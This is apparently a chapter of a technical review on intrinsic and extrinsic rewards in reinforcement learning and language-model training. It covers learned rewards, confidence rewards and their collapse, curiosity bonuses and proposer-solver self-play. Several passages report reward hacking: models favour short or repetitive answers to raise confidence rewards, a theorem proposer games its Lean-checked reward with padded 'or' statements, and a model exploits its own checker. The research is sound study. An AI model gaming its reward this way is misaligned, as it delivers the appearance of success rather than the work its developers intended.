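The 2018 method trains one reward and one policy together, which makes it hard to tell how much of the knowledge is in the reward. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) separates the reward from the policy. Each lifetime begins with a new random policy, which trains only on the intrinsic reward, and nothing but that reward carries over to the next lifetime. The outer update maximises task return over the whole lifetime, so it can favour an experiment that lowers return in one episode but raises it in later ones. The reward is a neural network that takes as input everything that has happened so far in the lifetime, including in earlier episodes.

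They tested this in small grid worlds:

- **Hidden goal:** the goal stays in the same place for a lifetime of 200 episodes. The network learned to reward visits to new places until the agent found the goal, and then to reward only going back there. A count bonus kept encouraging exploration after the goal was found.
- **Three objects:** object B is always bad, while A and C vary between lifetimes. The network learned to penalise B, encourage the agent to try A and C once each, and then reward whichever was better.
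- **Changing values:** A and C swap values every 250 episodes. The network learned to penalise the agent's current habit a few episodes before the swap, which made its policy less fixed and helped it adapt.

In the first case, curiosity emerged without being programmed, because looking in new places had been useful in earlier lifetimes, and it stopped when it was no longer useful.

The learned rewards also helped agents whose left and right actions were swapped, agents that could move diagonally as well, and agents with a different learning algorithm. Zheng and colleagues explain that a reward describes what to achieve, while a policy describes how to achieve it. A policy trained across many lifetimes learned faster than an agent with the learned reward as long as nothing changed, but it did poorly when its actions were swapped. So passing on the policy is usually better if the next agent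 will have the same body and actions.

### What a searched reward misses

In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether a reward found on some tasks helps on another. The reward is based on four "needs": seeing new views, picking things up, dropping them, and opening or closing doors or boxes. Each event reduces the matching need and earns the agent a reward, and some needs grow back. Twelve numbers set how strong each need is, how much an event reduces it and how fast it returns.

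One search drew 120 candidates at random. Another, CMA-ES, concentrated on the region around its most successful candidates. Both chose a reward by its results on two tasks with keys and doors. Metoyer then trained 20 new agents per reward on each of those tasks and on a third task that neither search had used. The main comparisons are more trustworthy than most because Metoyer published the tests before running the search. The scores are success rates averaged over training, so they reflect speed as well as final performance:

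| Reward added to the task reward | Door and key | Unlock and pick up | Key corridor (new task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Novelty within the episode | 0.60 | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| Random search | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| CMA-ES | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Needs designed by hand | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

The CMA-ES reward transferred better than novelty, but only 4 of the 20 agents learned to solve the new task reliably. All 20 did so with the hand-designed reward, which on that task was given only for picking up keys and opening the locked door. Metoyer suggests that the CMA-ES reward failed more often because the agent receives it only for the first door it opens in each episode, and the corridor has several. This explanation is plausible but untested.

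The search scores were also unreliable. Each came from only three runs per task, and all three CMA-ES finalists scored lower when Metoyer ran them again. A designer should therefore rerun the best candidates before choosing one.

Metoyer then gave agents with the CMA-ES reward an extra action, "reset", that instantly satisfied all their needs. Pressing reset at the start of an episode gives a reward of 0.64, the most the needs can provide in a whole episode. The average success rate on the door-and-key task fell from 0.83 to 0.14, below the 0.29 for agents with no added reward. An agent could press reset once and then solve the task, so the added reward didn't make giving up the best option. Metoyer's earlier study, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), found the same kind of failure with a hand-designed reward under which abandoning the task was not optimal. The trained agents pressed reset on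 only 8% of steps, less often than random behaviour would, and their other actions were also close to random. They seem to have failed to learn rather than become fixated on the button.

This is a limit of the optimal reward problem itself. The best reward is optimal only for the environments in $P$ and the agent $A$, and adding one action changes both. The search couldn't rule out rewards that were vulnerable to the button because the button wasn't yet in the environments.

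### Whether the two kinds differ in kind

Singh and colleagues conclude more broadly from their experiments that there are "no hard and fast features" that distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic reward. They see a continuum based on how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to the measure. Eating contributes directly, while opening a box contributes only because the agent may then eat. For animals, sex is closer to reproductive success than childhood play is, but neither is reproductive success itself.

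The box experiment supports part of this. The best reward function assigns 0.7 to some events and 0.2 to others, and the learning algorithm treats these values the same way. Someone who saw only these values couldn't tell which event was the task.

Two rewards produced by the same search can still differ in what they refer to. The optimal reward problem keeps the measure $F$ separate from the reward, so a designer can distinguish the two rewards by checking whether each formula refers to what $F$ counts. In the worm experiment, the reward for eating does, while the reward for actions not taken recently doesn't.

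Yu and colleagues also use the task objective to separate extrinsic from intrinsic rewards. Viteri and colleagues propose a standard that doesn't depend on a task, so by that standard a reward for information can be good whatever the user later wants. The reward for opening boxes, however, is useful only because the boxes contain food.

Learned rewards are the hardest to classify. Zheng and colleagues go by the reward's role. An extrinsic reward defines the task and an intrinsic reward helps the agent learn, so they call their own rewards intrinsic but "task-dependent". *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* goes by the source, and calls a reward intrinsic if the learner assigns it to its own experience. Both definitions would count the reward that trained the simulated robots as intrinsic, although it contained enough information about the task to replace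 the task reward. Asking what happens when the user changes the task gives a more useful answer:

| Reward | Does the formula refer to the task? | Did task results shape it? | What to do for a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of worms eaten | Yes | No, it defines the task | Replace it |
| Count bonus with a standard weight | No | No | Keep it |
| Payment for actions not taken recently, with a weight found by search | No | Yes, through the weight | Keep the formula and search for a new weight |
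| Neural network trained on task return | Not explicitly | Yes, throughout | Retrain it, unless the new task resembles the old ones |

The distinction based on the task works for reward formulas, and designers can use it to tell which formulas are reusable. Complete rewards, including their weights, fall on a continuum according to how much information about the task they carry. Even an ordinary count bonus carries a little if someone chose its mixing weight $\beta$ by comparing task returns, and a reward network with thousands of trained weights can carry much more. Metoyer's searched reward falls between these two. Its formula uses only general events such as picking something up, but its weights come from tasks with keys and doors, so there is little reason to expect it to help in a world without them.

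## Intrinsic and extrinsic rewards in language-model training

Developers train language models with both extrinsic and intrinsic rewards, but in this field "intrinsic reward" can mean a reward for being certain or for being uncertain. Each reward addresses a different problem with the usual task reward.

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action as the next token. The model is the policy, and one complete answer is an episode. The reward usually comes only at the end, and the discount factor is usually 1 because every answer has a limited length. For questions that the model answers in one response, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues,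 2026) uses a simpler description, in which the prompt is the state and the whole answer, including its reasoning, is a single action.

The verifiable rewards described earlier, such as a score of 1 for matching a reference answer or passing a set of tests, are extrinsic because somebody chose the question and decided what counts as solving it.

Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same question and compares their rewards:

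$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, $A_i$ is $+1.73$ for each correct answer and $-0.58$ for each wrong one. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the rewards don't differ, so the model learns nothing from the question.

### Scarce answer keys and shrinking variety

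Every new question needs a reference answer or a set of tests. These are expensive to write in expert fields, and they get harder to write as models approach or surpass the experts. Many open-ended questions have several good answers, so a single reference answer is not enough.

Training on correctness also narrows the range of what a model writes. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO and measured the entropy of its token choices. The entropy soon collapsed, and models with lower entropy gave less varied answers. The main cause was that each update makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely, so the model comes to favour methods that work early on over those it has hardly tried. The model also became more confident in its wrong answers, and the difference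 in probability between right and wrong answers shrank.

Performance can improve without this loss of variety. When the researchers added a term that rewarded entropy whenever it fell below its original level, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition kept improving and ended higher than without the term.

### One name for two opposite rewards

A confidence reward addresses the shortage of reference answers by using the model's certainty instead, on the assumption that a model is more often right when its certainty is high. A curiosity bonus is meant to counter the loss of variety. Training still uses the reference answers, but adds a reward for answers to which the model assigns a low probability.

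One confidence reward is the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens,

$$r_{\text{conf}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is everything the model wrote before token $t$. A curiosity bonus that uses the model's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is, takes exactly the opposite value:

$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

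Suppose the model gave each token in one answer a probability of 0.9, and each token in another a probability of 0.5. The confidence reward is higher for the first, more predictable answer (−0.11 versus −0.69), while the curiosity bonus is higher for the second, more surprising one (0.69 versus 0.11).

Other confidence rewards use the probabilities of all the tokens the model could have written next. Let $p_t$ be these probabilities at step $t$. Negative entropy is $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$, which is highest when one token has nearly all the probability at each step. Self-certainty is $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \text{KL}(U \,\Vert\, p_t)$, which measures how far the probabilities are from $U$, the uniform distribution over tokens. With a majority vote, the model answers the question several times, and each answer that agrees with the most common one gets a reward of 1, regardless of its token probabilities.

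None of these formulas refers to the correct answer, so they all count as intrinsic rewards. But an agent trained on a confidence reward still has a task, because a person wrote the question and wants the right answer. The confidence reward is a guess at a task reward that nobody has supplied.

### A vote for the wrong answer

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12. The model answers 15 in 60% of its attempts and 12 in the other 40%. With enough attempts, the vote goes to 15. If each round of training doubles the odds of the winning answer, the following happens:

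| Rounds of training | Answers 15 (wrong) | Answers 12 (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% |
| 3 | 92% | 8% |
| 4 | 96% | 4% |

For the question in the table, the average reward rises from 0.60 to 0.96 while accuracy falls from 40% to 4%. On a question that the model starts out getting right 60% of the time, the same process raises accuracy to 96%. If seven out of ten questions are of the second kind and three are of the first, overall accuracy rises from 54% to 68%. Overall accuracy can approach 70%, the share of questions on which the first vote was right, but it can't go higher if the questions don't affect one another.

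He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove a general version of this. They assume that training maximises the vote reward minus a penalty, with weight $\tau$, for moving away from the current model. If $p$ is the probability of the winning answer, the best policy for that round raises it to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\tau}}{p\,e^{1/\tau} + (1-p)}$$

This multiplies the odds by $e^{1/\tau}$, so doubling them corresponds to $\tau \approx 1.44$. In practice each round makes only one update, which moves the odds part of the way. He and colleagues show that the probability of the winning answer converges to 1 if the same answer keeps winning and its probability keeps rising. They extend the analysis to other confidence rewards and conclude that all of them "sharpen" the model, making its already likely answers more likely.

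They also tested this on 25 mathematics problems, training a fresh copy of the model on each one with the average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training made the model more confident in its preferred answer without changing whether that answer was correct. In the other three, the preferred answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

The proof's weak point is its assumption that the same answer keeps winning. This is reasonable for a single question, but a language model trains on thousands of questions with the same parameters, so an update for one question can change its answer to another.

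### The rise and fall of confidence rewards

He et al. trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training with a majority-vote reward matched or beat training with the correct answers on three competition benchmarks. Later, accuracy fell while the vote reward kept rising. They also tuned four settings for each of five confidence rewards, and nearly every configuration eventually got worse. Even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

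The rewards failed in different ways, and majority voting and self-certainty lasted longest. A reward equal to the probability of the whole answer favoured short answers, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.99, the joint probability is 0.90 for ten tokens and 0.37 for a hundred. Rewards that average over tokens avoid this but favour repetition, since a model can raise its average by adding text that is easy to predict.

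He et al. trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. Training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer, but with 512 or more the model always ended up reward hacking. Training was also stable when the model trained and was tested on the same 40 competition problems, which suits a user who wants better answers to a fixed set of questions and has no answer key.

More surprisingly, the model also improved on two competition benchmarks after training on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority votes were wrong, even though its confidence in its wrong answers to those problems increased. He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally. In support, they found that training on 512 problems moved the model's output probabilities about twice as far from their starting point as training on 32.

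*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers a more specific explanation, using an example of $N$ questions with two possible answers each. Each question has its own parameter, and one shared parameter pushes all the answers in the same direction, as a general preference for short answers or a particular number might. Each question's own parameter gets only $1/N$ of the training, so the model takes longer to settle on an answer to each question when there are more of them. Every question trains the shared parameter, so its growth doesn't slow down as questions are added. Before the model settles on individual answers, a small shared bias can grow until it determines every vote, and the model then gives the same answer to everything.

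In Ding's simulations, this happens once the number of questions passes roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 G}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared parameter, and $G$ is larger when the model starts out less certain. If the model initially gives its preferred answer 62% of the time, $G$ is about 0.51. The threshold is then about 500 questions for $\lambda = 0.1$ and about 2,000 for $\lambda = 0.05$. These values of $\lambda$ are illustrative, so the formula explains why a threshold exists but doesn't predict its value for a real language model. In a small neural network of the type used for language models, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

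He and colleagues also used the collapse to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary training with correct answers. They recorded the step at which fewer than 1% of the vote rewards were accurate, and found that models that reached this step later gained more from ordinary training. Across seven models, the test needed 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full training. They say that the test doesn't need reference answers, but measuring the accuracy of the rewards does, so a developer would need answers to at least a sample of the problems.

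### Confidence rewards for code

Majority voting is hard to apply to programs, because two correct programs can look completely different. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), Jin, Zhao and colleagues therefore tested four rewards based on token probabilities. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 programming problems and compared the results with those of GRPO training that used real tests.

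On the LiveCodeBench programming benchmark, the model trained with tests reached 15.4% after 100 steps. The model trained with negative entropy did better at first, peaking at 16.6% at step 30, but scores with all four confidence rewards then levelled off or declined. With self-certainty, the score fell to 9.3% by step 200.

By step 100, answers from the models trained with confidence rewards had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, while the model trained with tests still wrote about 5,300. The limit was 8,192 tokens, so some of the early gain may have come from more answers finishing within it. At step 80, with the limit doubled, the model trained with tests scored 17.9% and the best model trained with a confidence reward scored 14.7%. Confidence had risen for both right and wrong programs, so it had become a worse guide to which programs were right.

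Jin and colleagues also tried confidence rewards as a warm-up before training with tests. The model reached 15.1% after 50 steps of self-certainty and 40 steps of GRPO, about the same as training with tests from the start, but only 12.0% after 105 steps of self-certainty and the same 40 steps of GRPO. The difference was much smaller for two of the other rewards. A short warm-up might therefore reduce the amount of testing needed, but it didn't produce a better model.

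Training directly on the benchmark's 279 problems slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. This result is consistent with He and colleagues' finding that small sets are safe, because 279 lies between the sizes they found safe and unsafe, and they had used majority voting. But it means that a developer can't rely on a small training set alone.

### The case for confidence rewards

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that a model trained with majority voting sometimes becomes more accurate than its original votes. This could not happen if majority voting only sharpened each answer separately. They argue that the important unit is the batch, the set of questions behind each update. In a typical batch, a question's own vote accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, so the effect of the other questions can outweigh a wrong label.

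The effect of many wrong labels depends on whether they push the model in the same direction. If 100 wrong labels each push by 1 in unrelated directions, the combined push is only about 10, because the pushes mostly cancel out. If they all push in the same direction, the combined push is 100. The correct labels share a direction, presumably because good reasoning on one problem resembles good reasoning on another, so their pushes add up.

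Wilson and colleagues measured this on five models with up to 8 billion parameters. On average, the update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from correct answers, within the margin of error. Randomly reversing 20% of the correct labels didn't change the direction either. But when they chose which labels to reverse by answer length, the similarity fell from 1 to 0.29, and at 31% it became negative, so training would have made the model worse. The similarity for self-certainty was also measurably below 1, because self-certainty favours confident answers on every question.

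Wilson and colleagues' results support majority voting early in training. They trained one model and reported results up to step 20, well before the collapse that He and colleagues saw. By step 20, training with votes had raised the accuracy of single answers by 24 points, and training with correct answers had raised it by 26. The accuracy of the majority answer from 64 attempts rose by 3 and 10 points respectively. So training with votes taught the model to give its most common answer more reliably, but did much less to improve that answer.

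Wrong votes can still cause the later collapse. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that training became stable when the researchers left out questions with wrong votes. Before the collapse, the votes became steadily less accurate, and each round of training reinforced the new mistakes. These findings fit both Wilson and colleagues' account and Ding's, since scattered mistakes cancel out and shared ones grow.

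Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for a better confidence signal in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*. Their method gives the highest reward to the answer that would change the model's parameters least if the model trained on it. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 69.8% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 66.5% for self-certainty and 67.1% for training with correct answers. They also report steadier training.

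However, all their models came from the Qwen2.5 family, and Wilson and colleagues caution that Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 3-billion one on grade-school mathematics, 43% against 68%. This suggests it already had abilities it wasn't showing, perhaps because it didn't give its answers in the format the test required, and almost any reward might bring these out. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested majority voting and self-certainty on several combinations of model and subject. Only a model specialised in mathematics stayed stable on mathematics problems, and only with majority voting.

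Confidence rewards therefore seem useful when training is short or uses a small set of questions, and the model is already right more often than not. Most of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. A larger model's confident answers may be right more often, which should delay the collapse, but the model would still have no way to detect a mistake it makes consistently.

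### Checking answers outside the model

He et al. expect more from rewards that don't depend on what the model already believes, such as verifiable rewards for problems that are easier to check than to solve. A mathematical proof may take weeks to write, but the proof checker Lean can verify it in seconds, and Lean doesn't become less reliable as the model improves. Unlabelled text can also supply a reward, for example when a model reasons about what comes next in a document and then compares its prediction with the real text.

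Their own experiment used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model proposed a solution and then judged, in response to a separate prompt, whether it was correct. Using this judgement as the reward worked much better than using a confidence reward. The judgements became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own checker, but their accuracy then recovered while the true success rate kept rising.

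He and colleagues call this an external reward, although the judge was the same model. The experiment supports the value of easy checking, which is slightly different from the value of an independent checker. The method also depended on how well the model followed instructions. A basic version of the model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

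### Curiosity bonuses for language models

If reference answers are available, the remaining problem is the loss of variety. In *CDE* ("curiosity-driven exploration"), Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried a count bonus. They turned each answer into a list of numbers and counted how many fell into the same region. Most answers landed in the same few regions even when the reasoning differed, so the counts were a poor measure of novelty.

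They replaced the counts with the perplexity bonus $B$ from earlier. On its own, this would reward nonsense, because nonsense is surprising. They therefore limited its size relative to the correctness reward $r$:

$$\tilde r = r + \omega \min\!\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\; \alpha B\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ rescales the bonus, $\kappa$ sets the limit, and $\omega$ is a weight that falls during training. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with $\omega = \alpha = 1$ and $\kappa = 2$. The two answers from the earlier example would then earn:

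| | Predictable answer (0.9 per token) | Surprising answer (0.5 per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.11 | 1.50 |
| Wrong | −0.89 | −0.50 |

The largest reward goes to a surprising correct answer and the largest penalty to a confident mistake. With these settings, no wrong answer can receive a higher reward than a correct one. An entropy bonus would not make the same distinction, because entropy depends on the probabilities of all possible tokens, not on which one the model chose.

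The other bonus in the study works with PPO, an algorithm that trains a critic to predict the reward from a partly written answer. Dai and colleagues gave the critic several outputs and trained each on a different random part of the data. The bonus is the standard deviation of their predictions, with a similar limit. It resembles the disagreement bonus described earlier, but the outputs predict reward instead of the next observation. The researchers prove that this bonus estimates a count bonus in a simplified linear setting. It fell steadily during training, as a count bonus would.

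They tested both on a 4-billion-parameter model and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.2% |
| GRPO with the perplexity bonus | 50.6% |
| PPO | 46.5% |
| PPO with 2 critic outputs | 46.6% |
| PPO with 16 critic outputs | 48.6% |

On AIME 2024, the perplexity bonus raised accuracy from 20.8% to 23.3%, or less than one extra problem per attempt at the 30-problem competition. The chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts rose more, from 41.9% to 48.5%, as one would expect if the model had kept a wider range of methods.

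The gain depended on how the bonus faded. With a constant weight, the average was 48.2%, the same as with no bonus. A gradual linear decline gave 48.7%, and keeping the weight high before cutting it sharply gave 50.6%. Dai and colleagues compared these schedules on the same benchmarks used for the main result, so the best figure may be slightly too high. The bonus also kept the model more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, whereas under plain GRPO it ended up equally confident in both.

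### Models that set their own problems

A model can also run out of useful problems to train on. In proposer-solver training, one model writes problems and another tries to solve them, though one model can play both roles. The solver earns a reward for correct solutions, and the proposer earns one for problems of a suitable difficulty, much as an agent that sets its own goals tends to choose goals it sometimes reaches.

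If the solver succeeds in a fraction $s$ of its attempts, a common reward for the proposer, according to *CompassPlay* (2026), is

$$r = 1 - s \quad \text{if } 0 < s < 1, \qquad \text{otherwise } 0$$

With eight attempts, a problem that the solver gets right once receives a reward of 0.875, and one it gets right four times receives 0.5. A problem that it always or never solves receives zero, and GRPO couldn't learn from it anyway. This formula favours the hardest problems that are still solvable. R-Zero instead gives the highest reward when the solver is about 50% sure of its answer. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) uses difficulty to choose the solver's training problems. It discards those solved in none or all of eight attempts, and draws half of the training problems from those solved once or twice.

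The source of the solver's reward makes a large difference. R-Zero uses majority voting, so it has the same weaknesses as confidence rewards. It also seeks out problems on which the model is unsure, where the vote is least reliable. Absolute Zero trains on programming problems and gets its answers by running code. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes collapse as the default outcome unless developers filter the problems and tie the reward to something outside the model.

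An outside check on the solutions doesn't ensure that the problems are worth solving. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a proposer to write theorems for a solver, with Lean checking the proofs. Over a long training run, the proposer hacked its reward by writing needlessly complicated statements. More than 80% of its theorems ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or". These theorems were difficult enough to earn the reward, but proving them didn't help the solver prove others.

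Bailey and colleagues added a third role, a guide, which scores each theorem for clarity and for relevance to a problem the solver hasn't yet solved. The proposer's reward is the difficulty reward multiplied by this score. With the guide, a 7-billion-parameter model eventually solved more of the 3,323 target problems than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each. This comparison favors the small model because it had trained on those same problems and generated about 6.3 million attempts in total, compared with about 13,000 for the large one. In a fairer comparison, the researchers estimate from fitted curves that the guided method would eventually solve 7% more problems than ordinary reinforcement learning on the same set.

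Proposer-solver training is only partly free of a user's goal. The difficulty formula doesn't depend on the goal, since it is the same for problems about geometry or sorting. But whoever chooses Lean as the checker has decided that the model will learn to prove theorems, and a model rewarded for running code will learn to program. Bailey and colleagues also chose the target problems, and they wrote the guide's instructions after reading many generated theorems and noting their flaws. Yang, Fu and colleagues point out that people's intentions remain in the objectives, starting data, tools and environments even when nobody writes the individual problems.

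The agents left without a task on a simulated island had more freedom in this respect, because their activities didn't have to pass a checker to count. Proposer-solver training limits some of that freedom so that the reward can depend on success or failure. The user no longer has to write each problem, but still chooses the subject and decides what counts as a solution.
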